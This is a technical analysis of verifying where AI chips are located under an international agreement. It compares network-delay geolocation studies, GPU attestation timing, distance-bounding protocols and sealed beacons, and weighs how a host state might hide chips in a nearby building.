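
The median error doesn't show how large the errors are for the half of machines above it. This matters more for a declared facility than for scattered internet users, because all 100,000 chips on a campus share the same few connections. If an indirect route spoils the estimate for one chip, it probably spoils it for all of them. The verifier therefore needs to know the worst error at that campus.

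Abdou and colleagues designed their method to test location claims from users who may lie. They surround the claimed place with three servers and measure the delays among the servers and between each server and the user. Treating these delays as lengths, they compare the area of the triangle formed by the servers with the total area of the three triangles formed by the user and each pair of servers. The two areas are equal if the user is inside the servers' triangle, and the total is larger if the user is outside. Since only the proportions matter, congestion that slows all the connections equally has little effect.

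They tested the method on PlanetLab, a research network, using machines in the United States and Canada. It rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97 percent) when the machine was more than 200 kilometers from its claimed location. The smallest triangle that worked had the area of a circle with a radius of about 400 kilometers, roughly the size of Spain. They wanted to catch someone breaking into an online account or watching a video that is unavailable in their country. That person controls one computer and may slow its replies, but does not run a national network.

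Sheng and colleagues report uncertainty, which is closer to what a verifier needs. They checked 450 honest machines in the United States from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. They used rented cloud servers as landmarks, except in the largest test, where they used RIPE Atlas devices.

| Landmarks | Honest machines with uncertainty below 100 km | Honest machines with uncertainty below 1,000 km |
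|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The last row shows that more than half of the machines had an uncertainty above 100 kilometers in the test with 450 landmarks. IAPS's memo therefore overstates the test's precision by describing it as about equal to VerLoc's result of 100 kilometers. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement down the table mainly to the greater variety of internet providers among the landmarks. Some machines with poor connections to neighboring providers stayed above 1,000 kilometers even with 450 landmarks.

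They also tested 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba by assigning them false locations in the United States. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometers, so a limit at that distance caught them all. With 450 landmarks, the same limit rejected 5 percent of the honest machines, and with 22 landmarks it rejected 20 percent. A looser limit of 1,500 kilometers cut the false rejections to 2 percent but let a tenth of the false claims through. The machines with false locations answered pings normally, so the experiment shows how well the method catches a false address but not how well it would work against someone who also controls the connection.

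Few measurements on AI chips have been published. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that a rudimentary version of the delay check has worked on NVIDIA's H100, but they give no accuracy figure. They rate the method's effectiveness as high for export controls, where the task is to make smuggling harder and more expensive.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) give distances in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could check the advertised location without the provider's help. One run used 30 responding landmarks, none nearby, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers. Its results could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

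They then timed a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, from 169 RIPE Atlas probes. One probe reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered position was wrong, and they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the claimed data center. The nearest probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 kilometers of that probe if the signal traveled at fiber speed, or about 118 at vacuum speed. An older V100 chip had no probe as close to it, and the same method placed it only within 270 kilometers.

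These are good results for an ordinary network, and the B200 figure is close to what a search around the campus would require. However, Alpay and Alpay tested their method against wrong locations as far apart as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, not against a building in the next town. The providers were not trying to mislead them. The timed replies came from an open network port on the host machine and were not signed by the GPU. The same record includes a fingerprint of the GPU's internal timing, but the timed reply shows only where the port is. Alpay and Alpay limit their claims to cooperative hosts and describe the precision as metropolitan to continental.

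### Detecting a move by a change in delay

A lasting change in a chip's usual delay can reveal that the chip has moved, even when the location estimate is poor. Most of the extra delay from indirect routing stays the same from day to day, so it cancels out when new measurements are compared with earlier ones.

The change in round-trip time depends on the direction of the move. If the host state in the running example moves chips 15 kilometers directly away from the landmark, the round trip grows by 150 microseconds at fiber speed. If it moves them 15 kilometers at right angles to the line from the landmark, the distance grows from 60 kilometers to √(60² + 15²), or about 61.85 kilometers, which adds between 18 and 19 microseconds.

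Enough pings could reveal even the smaller shift despite random variation. On the Taipei–Tokyo route, individual replies varied with a standard deviation of 1.12 milliseconds, about 60 times the shift. If that variation were purely random, the verifier could detect the shift with about 30,000 pings before the move and 30,000 after it, which is a feasible number. A 60-kilometer connection should also vary less than this 2,100-kilometer one.

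The cause of the shift would be harder to identify. A network operator could produce about the same change as the sideways move by sending the traffic through a cable 2 kilometers longer, and so could a new router on the campus. IAPS advises comparing readings over hours or days and acting only on a consistent pattern. This filters out temporary congestion, but rerouted traffic produces a pattern as consistent as a relocated chip does.

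Several landmarks would help distinguish a move from a change of equipment. With three of them evenly spaced around the campus, a 15-kilometer move in any direction changes the ideal round trip to at least one by about 130 microseconds. Some of the times would rise and others would fall, whereas a new router at the campus entrance would slow all three replies equally. The test works only if the hidden building has its own direct connections. If its traffic still runs through the campus, all three times rise together, as they would with a new router.

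The verifier might treat every lasting change in delay as a reason to inspect. This could work for one consolidated facility whose network rarely changes, if the host state agreed to report maintenance in advance. It would catch a careless move of the chips, but not a move by a host state that had added delay to its replies from the start.

### Added delay and unusually fast links

Added delay affects an estimate of the most likely location differently from a bound on distance. Slower replies count as a sign of greater distance in the estimate, so someone who slows the replies to some landmarks more than others can push it in a chosen direction. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that such attacks could shift an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Shorter shifts were more likely to escape detection.

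A distance bound cannot mislead the verifier in this way, because extra delay only widens the circles in which the chip could be. If the verifier refuses to clear any chip that responds too slowly, it must choose between a strict limit that fails many chips still at their declared sites and a loose one under which a chip could be moved without detection.

Unusually fast links are more dangerous to a calibrated bound because they can make it false. Suppose the landmarks are calibrated for traffic that moves at 4/9 of the vacuum speed of light. A chip with a direct private fiber could then be 1.5 times as far away as the calculated bound, or 450 kilometers for a 300-kilometer bound. With a link at the full vacuum speed, it could be 2.25 times as far away, or 675 kilometers. These are physical upper limits, and real equipment would fall short of them. IAPS found no published calculation of how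 much an adversary could gain in practice.

Most of the research does not consider a machine with a better connection than any that the landmarks have measured. Sheng and colleagues prove that a dishonest machine cannot be farther from its claimed location than their calculated uncertainty, but the proof assumes that their curve never underestimates a machine's distance. A machine with such a connection could break that assumption. Gondree and Peterson, however, state that their method for cloud data works only if there is no private network much better than the internet.

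IAPS's original report says that leasing private fiber would probably not be a considerable challenge for a determined adversary. Its later memo says that such attacks take significant resources and specialized knowledge, and that other network evidence might expose them. The memo's view may be fair for a smuggler, but a host state can lay its own cables and regulates the companies that own the others. In a treaty, the verifier should therefore expect fast links to be available and use the speed of light in a vacuum.

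Fast links help the host state mainly when it has moved a chip far away and needs to make it look near. Ordinary fiber is enough to hide a move to the building 15 kilometers from the campus.

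## What a landmark at the facility could resolve

The verifier can't easily rule out the building 15 kilometers from the campus by timing replies from afar, because the replies cross 60 kilometers of network that the host state can rearrange. Under an agreement, the verifier could put a landmark on the campus, at the fence or in the hall where the chips run. IAPS thinks many landmarks close to a site might allow location checks precise to a single data center. It saw little use for short-range radio tags, which work over distances from a centimeter to 100 meters, because someone would have to install base stations in the data centers beforehand. It made an exception for cases where an agreement already requires such equipment and the tags can prove their identity more securely. A treaty could meet at least the first of these conditions by requiring the base stations.

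A landmark inside the facility's fence would also help with data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security, because challenges and replies would never have to leave the site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists such data centers as an unsolved problem for delay checks.

### From microseconds to meters

If the verifier controls the landmark and its clock, the precision of the check depends on how much of the round-trip time the verifier cannot account for. The table converts this timing uncertainty into distance. A microsecond is a thousandth of a millisecond.

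| Total timing uncertainty | Distance in fiber | Distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 100 microseconds | 10 km | 15 km |
| 10 microseconds | 1 km | 1.5 km |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | 150 m |
| 0.1 microseconds | 10 m | 15 m |

A direct cable from the landmark to the servers avoids the internet's detours and queues. If the cable is 500 meters long, light takes 5 microseconds to travel through it and back. Even if the verifier assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 5-microsecond round trip limits the distance to 750 meters.

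Ordinary network equipment would cancel much of this gain. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, simulated a location check over mobile radio in which each router added about 65 microseconds to the round trip, the same delay as 6.5 kilometers of fiber. They suggest that the verifier add known delays like these to the time limit, which works as long as the chip's owner cannot remove them. In their simulation, using ten routers instead of three raised the time limit by 0.46 milliseconds. A host state that secretly bypassed the seven extra routers could use the saved time to hide a chip 46 kilometers away over fiber, or up to 69 kilometers away if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier therefore needs a cable that it has installed or inspected.

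### Why being close is not enough

The chip also needs time to produce its answer. Suppose the verifier wants to confirm that a chip is within a distance *r* of the landmark. It assumes a signal speed *v*, allows a time *p* for processing and accepts any reply that arrives within 2*r*/*v* + *p*. If the fastest possible processing takes a time *q*, a chip at distance *x* can reply after 2*x*/*v* + *q*. It passes the check as long as

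*x* ≤ *r* + *v* × (*p* − *q*) / 2.

*p* − *q* is the response-time slack, and the last term is the extra distance that slack can hide. Moving the landmark closer makes *r* smaller but doesn't change the last term. Even if the landmark is right next to where the chip should be, a millisecond of slack lets the chip be 100 kilometers away over fiber, or 150 kilometers at vacuum speed.

The design by Rajaraman and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They would put a private 5G base station at every approved site and a radio inside the same package as the GPU, so that the timed messages bypass the server around it. In the simulation, with the chip 300 meters from the base station, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds, and accepting 99.9 percent of honest replies required a time limit of 5.72 milliseconds. By their calculation, that gap of about 2.6 milliseconds could hide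 260 kilometers of fiber. If the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the gap could hide 390 kilometers.

They also tested what would happen if the owner moved the chip and connected it to the approved base station by fiber. The check rejected 1 percent of replies when the fiber was 50 kilometers long, 27 percent at 150 kilometers and all of them at 300 kilometers or more. This would be useful against smuggling, but fiber to the building 15 kilometers from the campus would add only 0.15 milliseconds, so a time limit with 2.6 milliseconds of slack would almost never detect the move.

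Most of the delay in the simulation came from the rules for sharing the radio channel. A 5G device normally has to ask the base station for permission to transmit, and in a detailed trace this took 2.27 milliseconds of a typical 3.65-millisecond round trip. Reserving transmission times in advance would avoid the request, but the simulator could not model this. A cable would avoid any wait for radio time. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that the chip's cryptography takes only about 10 microseconds, because it uses a fast cipher with a shared key instead of a signature.

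The researchers calculated slack from the fastest honest reply they observed, but a cheat might be able to produce a faster one. They call the result an estimate rather than a security guarantee, and they leave open how a verifier could calibrate the time limit without interference from the chip's owner. Here too, a host state could slow its chips during calibration and return them to full speed after moving them to the hidden building.

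### The path of an answer

According to an implementation memo that builds on IAPS's report, most current accelerators cannot run the location check themselves, so the server's main processor has to handle it and pass along messages that the accelerator has signed. The landmark's challenge arrives at the server's network card, and the operating system hands it to a program on the main processor. The program passes it to the GPU's driver, which sends it to the GPU over the PCIe bus. A protected part of the GPU signs the answer, which returns by the same route.

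Software on the main processor can add delays that vary widely. Rajaraman and colleagues cite measurements of software that forwards packets in a mobile network. An ordinary version had a median delay of 77 microseconds and a 99th percentile of 517. A version that took packets straight from the network card had a median of 8.2 microseconds and a 99th percentile of 16.2. The gap between the median and the 99th percentile was therefore 440 microseconds in the first version and 8 in the second, equivalent to 44 kilometers and 800 meters of fiber. Forwarding a packet is a different job from passing a challenge to a GPU, but the comparison suggests that the choice of software can matter more than a 15-kilometer move.

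The bus is fast by comparison. A simple read across it typically takes around a microsecond, though security features can add to this. When an NVIDIA GPU runs in confidential mode, which encrypts its traffic with the main processor, every transfer requires extra copying between protected and unprotected memory (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *EnclaveX*).

The H100 has a hardware root of trust on the chip, according to ACM Queue. All the chip's later security checks depend on this component. When the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key from a secret built into its hardware and measurements of its firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system. When a verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, the GPU includes it in a report on the state of its firmware and signs the report with the key.

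This procedure is meant to show that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, so its speed hardly matters. NVIDIA says the exchange typically happens once, at startup. The driver and the GPU use SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices prove their identity to each other. According to the documentation of *SPDM Responder Validator*, a conformance test, a device can report that it is not ready if its cryptography takes too long, and the requester then asks again later. That is sensible for a check at startup, but it makes the response time unpredictable.

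### How long current chips take

Schambach and colleagues measured attestation 100 times on a server with an H200, one of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and an Intel processor. It took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. The program that checked the results ran on the same server, so none of this was network delay. If a verifier counted all of it as signal travel time, the chip could be up to 174,000 kilometers away at vacuum speed, more than four times the Earth's circumference. A verifier who subtracted the average would still have to allow for the variation, and one standard deviation corresponds to 3,100 kilometers of fiber.

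These figures cover much more than the GPU's signature. They also include the time the Intel processor took to produce a signed report about itself and the time the checking program spent on the evidence. That program did not verify Intel's report, because Intel's checking software could not handle the pre-production test server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) gives about 1.1 seconds for Intel's attestation alone on a local server but only 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud, and attributes the difference to configuration and perhaps stored results. The GPU may therefore account for only a small part of the 1.16 seconds. Subtracting one study's figure from the other's would not show how much, because they used different machines.

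No one appears to have published how long a Hopper GPU takes to sign a report by itself, or any attestation time for a Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical to Hopper's but gives no times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested the B200 in confidential mode but did not time attestation. NVIDIA or any owner of these chips could probably take these measurements quickly. The most useful figures would be the fastest time, the slowest honest time and how much raising the clock speed changes the fastest time.

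*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that a simpler operation, producing a single signed report on an AMD server processor, took about 4.4 to 4.7 milliseconds. The processor handled requests one at a time, so when ten programs requested reports at once, the last waited about 44 milliseconds. A verifier who allowed for one other request in the queue would add 4.4 milliseconds of slack, enough to hide an extra 440 kilometers of fiber.

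The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose as a replacement for keys take even longer to produce, about 2.9 seconds on an H200. Tee and Happel warn that an adversary could use variation in computing time to hide a move, or could gain time by improving the code or running the chip at a higher clock speed. A 1 percent speedup would save 29 milliseconds. The table shows how far a chip could move under three assumptions about timing.

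| Operation | Typical time | Assumed slack | Hidden distance in fiber | Hidden distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of an H200 and its Intel processor | 1.16 s | 31 ms (one standard deviation) | 3,100 km | 4,700 km |
| Fingerprint of an H200 | 2.9 s | 29 ms (1 percent speedup) | 2,900 km | 4,350 km |
| Signed report from an AMD processor, no queue | 4.4–4.7 ms | 0.3 ms (observed range) | 30 km | 45 km |

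Even the AMD processor's report is too slow and variable to rule out that the chip is in the hidden building 15 kilometers away. The verifier would have to know the shortest possible time for a 4.4-millisecond operation to within 100 microseconds, or about 2 percent. If the host state made the operation 4 percent faster than the verifier thought possible, it would gain 176 microseconds, enough for a chip in the hidden building to answer on time over ordinary fiber.

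### Timing a simple reply and signing later

Cryptographers found a way to keep the slow signature out of the timed exchange long before anyone proposed locating AI chips. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced the first *distance-bounding protocol* in 1993. Applied to a chip and a landmark, it has three steps:

1. The chip chooses a series of random bits, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. It sends the landmark a commitment, a coded value that fixes these bits without revealing them.
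2. The landmark sends a random bit *c*₁ and starts its clock. The chip immediately replies with *c*₁ ⊕ *m*₁, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. They repeat this with a new pair of bits in each round, and the landmark times every reply.
3. The chip reveals its random bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. The landmark checks the signature, the commitment, the replies and their times.

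The commitment prevents a distant chip from cheating by answering early. Suppose the chip sends its reply before the landmark's bit has arrived, to make up for the longer journey. Without a commitment, it could send any bit and later claim whichever *m* made the reply correct. Because the chip has already committed to *m*, it has to guess the landmark's bit and is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, its chance of guessing every bit is less than one in a million.

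The signature protects against another device that sits near the landmark and impersonates the chip. That device does not have the chip's random bits, so it has to guess the replies. It could try to get the bits by sending the chip guessed challenges beforehand, but the chip would include any wrong guesses in the record it signs, and the landmark would detect that they did not match the challenges it sent.

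The signature can take a second or more without affecting the distance bound, because the landmark has already stopped its clock. The timed part contains only one of the simplest operations a circuit can perform, so the verifier can set the processing allowance *p* to zero and count the whole round trip as travel. The verifier no longer needs to know how fast a cheat could possibly compute, and the host state has no calibration to manipulate.

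In 2005, Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn adapted the idea to radio tags, which are simpler devices, with a protocol that needs no signature at the end. The tag and the reader use a shared secret to prepare two lists of bits, and the tag answers from one list or the other depending on the challenge. This is easier for a cheap tag, but an attacker who questions the tag in advance has a three-in-four chance of answering each round correctly, so the reader needs about 48 rounds to reduce the attacker's chance of success to one in a million. An AI chip that can already sign messages does not need this compromise.

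In 2010, Kasper Rasmussen and Srdjan Čapkun demonstrated a specially built radio circuit that could receive a challenge, process it and send the reply in less than a nanosecond, a thousandth of a microsecond. A cheat who eliminated that delay could appear at most about 15 centimeters closer.

Brands and Chaum used single bits to keep the timed messages as short as possible. For a data center, the landmark could send a 128-bit random number in one network packet, and the chip could combine it with 128 secret bits of its own, making the reply practically impossible to guess. The smallest Ethernet packet is 64 bytes long and takes about 51 nanoseconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Even a cheater who could exploit all of that time would gain less than 8 meters, which is negligible when the nearest suspicious building is 15 kilometers away.

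The protocol locates whatever holds the secret bits during the timed exchange. If the GPU shares them with the server's main processor to speed up the replies, the processor could answer from the campus while the GPU signs the record from the hidden building. The GPU must therefore send each timed reply itself, without sharing the bits beforehand.

### What firmware can do and what needs new hardware

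Existing GPUs already store a secret key, accept fresh random numbers and sign reports, so new firmware could probably handle the steps before and after the timed exchange. The manufacturer would have to add a function that chooses the secret bits, commits to them and later signs the record.

The GPU could sign a record of the exchange without a firmware change, but this would not show that the GPU gave the timed replies. The verifier would compress the record into a short code and send it to the GPU in place of the usual fresh random number, and the GPU would include the code in an ordinary signed report. The signature would show only that the GPU had received the code, which could happen even if another device had given the replies.

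Firmware might also be fast enough for the timed reply itself, if the check only has to rule out a building 15 kilometers away. The GPU's security processor would have to check for the challenge, combine two numbers and return the result. The program on the main processor would have to take packets straight from the network card, since ordinary software could use up the whole time limit. Together, these steps might take a few tens of microseconds, but this is a guess that needs testing on a real server. The security processor may also have to finish other work before it detects the challenge.

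Ordinary GPU code offers another possible route. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes challenges at random times that make the GPU compute a code from data stored in its own memory. The GPU can usually do this faster than if the data had to cross the bus, so a fast response helps show that the data is in the GPU's memory. The GPU can keep doing its normal work during the challenge, which is convenient but could make response times vary more. Computing a code from a block of memory also takes much longer than combining two short numbers, which gives a cheater more room to speed it up.

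A new circuit in the GPU package would solve most of these problems. It would hold the secret bits, combine them with the challenge and connect to the landmark without going through the server. Rajaraman and colleagues make a similar argument for placing their radio in the package. If the radio were elsewhere, the owner could lengthen its link to the GPU, and the verifier would have to allow for that link in its time limit. But the circuit would have to be built into future chips, and an agreement would also have to cover the many chips already in use.

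A modified network card could work with existing GPUs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's current network cards, which can prove their identity and firmware state and support a challenge command (NVIDIA, 2025). With suitable hardware or firmware, such a card could answer the landmark without waiting for the main processor.

However, this would locate the card, not the GPU. A host state could leave the card on the campus and move the GPU, which could still sign messages over a long cable. To prevent this, the card would have to run a second timed exchange with the GPU across the bus. If the whole exchange took 2 microseconds, the GPU could be at most 300 meters from the card. The GPU would still need a way to answer within that time.

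Many network cards can already record when a packet arrives and leaves, because data centers use these times to synchronize clocks. A card could sign both times, and the landmark could subtract the time the packet spent in the server. This would make a slow reply usable, but the verifier would have to trust the card's clock. A host state that altered a card to overstate the time in the server by 100 microseconds could hide a 15-kilometer move. A distance-bounding protocol avoids this risk because only the landmark keeps time.

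According to the implementation memo, some newer products combine the main processor and the GPU in one unit, which limits the distance between them. A timed reply from the processor would be better evidence of where the GPU is in these products. The verifier would still need to know that the host state could not separate the two and keep both working.

### Separating the campus from the hidden building

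Suppose the verifier places a landmark on the example campus and connects it to the servers with 500 meters of fiber. If the host state moves a chip to the building 15 kilometers away and connects it to the campus by ordinary fiber, each round trip takes at least 150 microseconds. A perfectly straight radio link at vacuum speed would reduce this to 100 microseconds.

A reply that arrives in less than 100 microseconds therefore proves that the device that sent it is not in the hidden building. The campus cable takes up 5 of those microseconds, which leaves 95 for the network card, the main processor, the bus and the GPU. Judging by the available measurements, current attestation cannot meet this limit. A distance-bounding protocol in new firmware might meet it with a direct cable and fast network software, and a dedicated circuit almost certainly would.

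The landmark could be at the fence instead of in the machine hall, which could matter to a host state that does not want foreign equipment near its computers. From the fence, it might need 1.5 kilometers of cable to reach the farthest servers. The round trip through the cable would take 15 microseconds, leaving 85 microseconds for everything else.

The same landmark could also distinguish the two declared campuses, A and B, which are 20 kilometers apart in the same metropolitan area. Moving a chip from A to B adds at least 133 microseconds to a round trip from a landmark at A. The verifier could therefore confirm that each chip registered at A is there, rather than only that it is at one of the two sites.

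In the earlier probability example, a strict limit at the campus would mean that a moved chip could pass only through some other failure, such as a stolen key. If the chance of such a failure is again 2 percent, the likelihood ratio for the nearby move rises from 1 to 47.5. A verifier who starts 90 percent sure that the chip has stayed would be about 99.8 percent sure after one compatible reading, instead of about 95 percent.

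Failing the check would still not prove that a chip had moved. But on a short, private connection, the verifier could repeat the exchange thousands of times and keep the fastest reply. A chip on the campus would need only one reply within the time limit to pass, and repetition would not help a chip in the hidden building because its replies would always take too long. Chips on the campus should therefore fail far less often than they do over the internet.

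### Separating two adjacent buildings

Suppose the campus has a machine hall near the fence, and a warehouse stands 200 meters from the landmark, just outside the declared area. Moving a chip to the warehouse adds 2 microseconds to the round trip over straight fiber, or 1.3 microseconds at vacuum speed. An honest chip's whole reply has to arrive within 1.3 microseconds.

If the chip is at the end of 100 meters of fiber, the signal's round trip through the cable takes 1 microsecond. That leaves a third of a microsecond for the chip to respond, which is less than a typical exchange across the server's bus takes. A GPU could not respond that quickly through firmware or an ordinary network card, so the chip would need a dedicated circuit with its own connection to the landmark.

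Radio would give the chip more time, because the signal would travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip 100 meters away would have about two thirds of a microsecond to answer. But IAPS says that metal and radio interference in data centers are obstacles to GPS, and they could also disturb a signal between a landmark and a chip. A radio signal that bounced off several racks would take longer to arrive, so some chips might fail the check even though they are in their declared facility.

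Confirming that a chip is anywhere on the campus, as a containment claim requires, is almost as demanding. The campus is 1 kilometer across, so a single landmark at its center would have to show that the chip was within 500 meters. Light in a vacuum covers that distance and back in 3.3 microseconds, so any slower reply would fail the check. A chip 400 meters away over straight fiber would fail despite being well inside the fence, because the signal's travel alone would take 4 microseconds.

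The verifier could deal with this by putting a landmark in every machine hall and keeping the cables short. If a hall's landmark were 300 meters from the nearest point on the fence, the limit would be 2 microseconds. A chip at the end of a 100-meter cable could take up to 1 microsecond of that to respond. Halls closer to the fence would need shorter cables or faster circuits.

The precision the verifier needs therefore depends on what surrounds the facility. If the nearest building that could run the chips is several kilometers away, a landmark at the fence and a reply within tens of microseconds may be enough. If an undeclared building stands across the street, the verifier needs landmarks inside the halls, and the chips need a circuit that current accelerators do not appear to have.

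## Who controls a beacon on the host state's territory

A *beacon* is a landmark or radio device that the verifier installs in or beside a declared facility. A landmark in a machine hall can place a chip to within a few hundred meters, but only if its measurements are not falsified and it stays where the verifier put it. The host state controls the doors, guards and electricity around the beacon, so the beacon's value depends on whether the state can tamper with it or move it without the verifier finding out.

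### Nearer landmarks are easier to take over

According to IAPS's original report, having many landmarks close to a site would defeat most attempts to fake a location by speeding up or slowing down every reply, and might allow checks at the level of a single data center. But the landmarks would also be within the host state's reach. In IAPS's example, the Chinese military could get physical access to landmarks inside China. Someone with physical access can plug in a device that reads and changes a server's memory directly. They can also carry out a *cold boot attack*, in which they cut the power, restart the machine at once and read secret keys that are still in the memory chips.

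A host state that wants to cheat gains more from controlling a landmark than from controlling the cables. No cable carries a signal faster than light, so even if the state controls the cables, an uncompromised landmark always gives the verifier a true upper limit on the chip's distance. If the state controls the landmark, it can change the recorded time so that a chip on another continent appears to have answered in 5 microseconds. IAPS adds that changing the time may be more reliable than interfering with traffic, because the attacker does not have to allow for congestion.

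According to IAPS, a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues on checking where cloud data is stored showed that an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. IAPS says the size of the shift depends on how many landmarks there are, how many the adversary controls and how much it alters their times, so the 700-kilometer figure can't be applied to a campus. A facility with one beacon is more exposed, since whoever captures that beacon controls every local reading.

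Remote landmarks limit what a captured beacon can hide. In the running example, three honest landmarks 60 kilometers from the campus can place a chip within 30 to 43 kilometers of it, assuming perfect connections and signals at the speed of light in a vacuum. A false report from the beacon could therefore hide a move to the building 15 kilometers away, but not a move abroad. As long as the remote landmarks stay honest, capturing the beacon removes only the extra precision it was meant to provide.

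In its later memo, IAPS suggests running each landmark's software in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the verifier can check remotely. This makes the software harder to replace, but it also needs an accurate clock. If the host state could make the clock run at half speed during an exchange, a 150-microsecond round trip to the hidden building would appear to take 75. A clock that always ran slow would soon be noticeably behind clocks elsewhere, but one that slowed only during exchanges might not be. The beacon should therefore have its own clock and network port inside the same protected casing.

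IAPS puts the harder cases of treaty verification in its most demanding threat category, in which the adversary has large resources and does not mind being discovered. It says protection against such an adversary has to be provably secure. But a host state that wants an agreement to survive probably does mind being discovered, so a device that it cannot break into without leaving traces may be enough.

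### Outvoting a captured landmark

One defense is to use enough landmarks that a few dishonest ones cannot change the result. Sheng and colleagues designed their method for a network whose members do not trust each other. The verifier decides how many dishonest landmarks to tolerate. In each direction from the claimed site, it discards that many of the tightest distance limits and uses the next one. If no more than that number of landmarks are dishonest, at least one honest landmark gave a limit at least as tight, so the machine cannot be farther away than the limit used.

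This protection makes the location check less precise. In the earlier example, three landmarks evenly spaced around the campus received replies a tenth of a millisecond slower than the ideal, which placed the chip within just under 17 kilometers of the campus, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. If the verifier wants to tolerate false reports from one of the three landmarks, the limit grows to about 77 kilometers. With six landmarks, the verifier could tolerate false reports from two and still have a limit of about 36 kilometers.

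Sheng and colleagues tested the idea with 450 landmarks in and around the United States, of which 2, 5 or 10 percent were dishonest. They report a classification error of 12 percent when 2 percent of the landmarks were dishonest, and accuracy fell as that share grew. They recovered between 2 and 6 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring a 60-degree sector around the direction with the greatest uncertainty. That may be acceptable for a blockchain service, but a treaty verifier would leave a sixth of the surroundings unchecked, and a hidden building could be in that sector.

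The method does not protect a beacon on the campus. A beacon gives a much tighter limit than landmarks 60 kilometers away, so a rule that discards the tightest limit discards the beacon's. The verifier could avoid this by installing several beacons, but Sheng and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the adversary controls less than a set share of the landmarks and that these are scattered at random. Four beacons on one campus stand behind the same fence and guards, so if the host state can open one unnoticed, it can probably open all four.

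If different operators ran the landmarks, the landmarks would be less likely to fail together, but one side or the other would reject some operators. Avellar and Grunewald note that NVIDIA's system estimates locations from delays to servers that NVIDIA runs. That suits a manufacturer checking on its customers, but in an agreement between the United States and China, it would make the Chinese government rely on an American company.

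### When the beacon moves with the chips

The host state can defeat a beacon by moving it, without breaking into it. Suppose it moves the campus beacon and 5,000 chips to the hidden building and reconnects them with the same 500 meters of cable. Signals still take 5 microseconds to reach the chips and return. The signatures are valid, the clock is accurate, and the chips are within 750 meters of the beacon, but the verifier wrongly believes that the beacon is still on the campus.

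Adding beacons to a campus makes each reading more precise, but it also makes it easier for the host state to remove some of the chips undetected. If the campus has only one beacon, moving it with some of the chips would make the 95,000 chips left behind fail the check. The host state would have to move everything or copy the beacon's secret key into a second device. But telling adjacent buildings apart requires short-range checks, which need a beacon in every hall. The host state could then move one hall's chips and beacon together, and the other halls would still pass.

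Beacons still make the verifier's task easier. The verifier has to locate only a handful of beacons, which then locate the chips, rather than locate 100,000 chips itself across a network that the host state controls. It can also design the beacons with antennas, good clocks and strong casings that would be impractical on every chip.

### Keeping the beacon in place

An inspector can put a *seal* on the beacon, a tag or loop that nobody can remove and replace without visible damage. A seal across the lid shows only that nobody opened the box, and the host state can move the box without opening it. The seal therefore has to tie the beacon to something immovable, for example with a loop of optical fiber that runs through the casing and around a structural column. If the beacon continuously sends light through the fiber, it can alert the verifier when someone cuts the loop, whereas a passive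 seal reveals the move only at the next inspection.

A tamper-detecting enclosure protects the key. Fine conducting tracks cover the inside of the casing, and a battery-powered circuit erases the key if anyone drills through them. This makes it much harder to copy the beacon or alter its clock. A motion sensor could also trigger erasure if someone lifted the box, but it would react to earthquakes and to cleaners bumping the box too. Each false alarm would leave the facility without a working beacon until an inspector arrived. The beacon should probably report movement instead and let the verifier decide how to respond.

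The host state will be suspicious of a sealed foreign box next to its most valuable computers, and may want to take it apart to make sure it is not a listening device. Doing so would destroy the verifier's confidence in the box. The verifier could instead bring several identical beacons and let the host state choose one to install and others to dismantle. Limiting the beacon's connection to the short timed messages would also make it harder to use the beacon to collect other information.

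Timing signals between beacons can reveal that one has been moved away from the others. If the host state moves one hall's beacon 15 kilometers away, signals between it and the others take at least 100 microseconds longer to make the round trip, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. But if all the beacons move together in the same arrangement, the timings don't change. Some beacons must therefore be somewhere else, preferably where the host state cannot easily move them.

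Radio is better than cable for the link to these outer stations. Over fiber, a landmark 60 kilometers away can at best show that the campus is within 90 kilometers. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so the distance bound can be very close to the true distance. Suppose three outer stations surround the campus, and each measures the round trip to the beacon with an uncertainty of 0.1 microseconds, equivalent to 15 meters. By the formula Sheng and colleagues use, the beacon can be at most about 30 meters from its assigned place.

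The host state can add delay to a radio reply, which makes the beacon appear farther from a station, but it can't make the beacon appear closer. Moving the beacon in any direction takes it farther from at least one of the three stations. The check requires a clear line of sight, so stations tens of kilometers away would need to be on tall masts or hilltops. They would also be on the host state's territory, unless the facility were near an embassy or a border.

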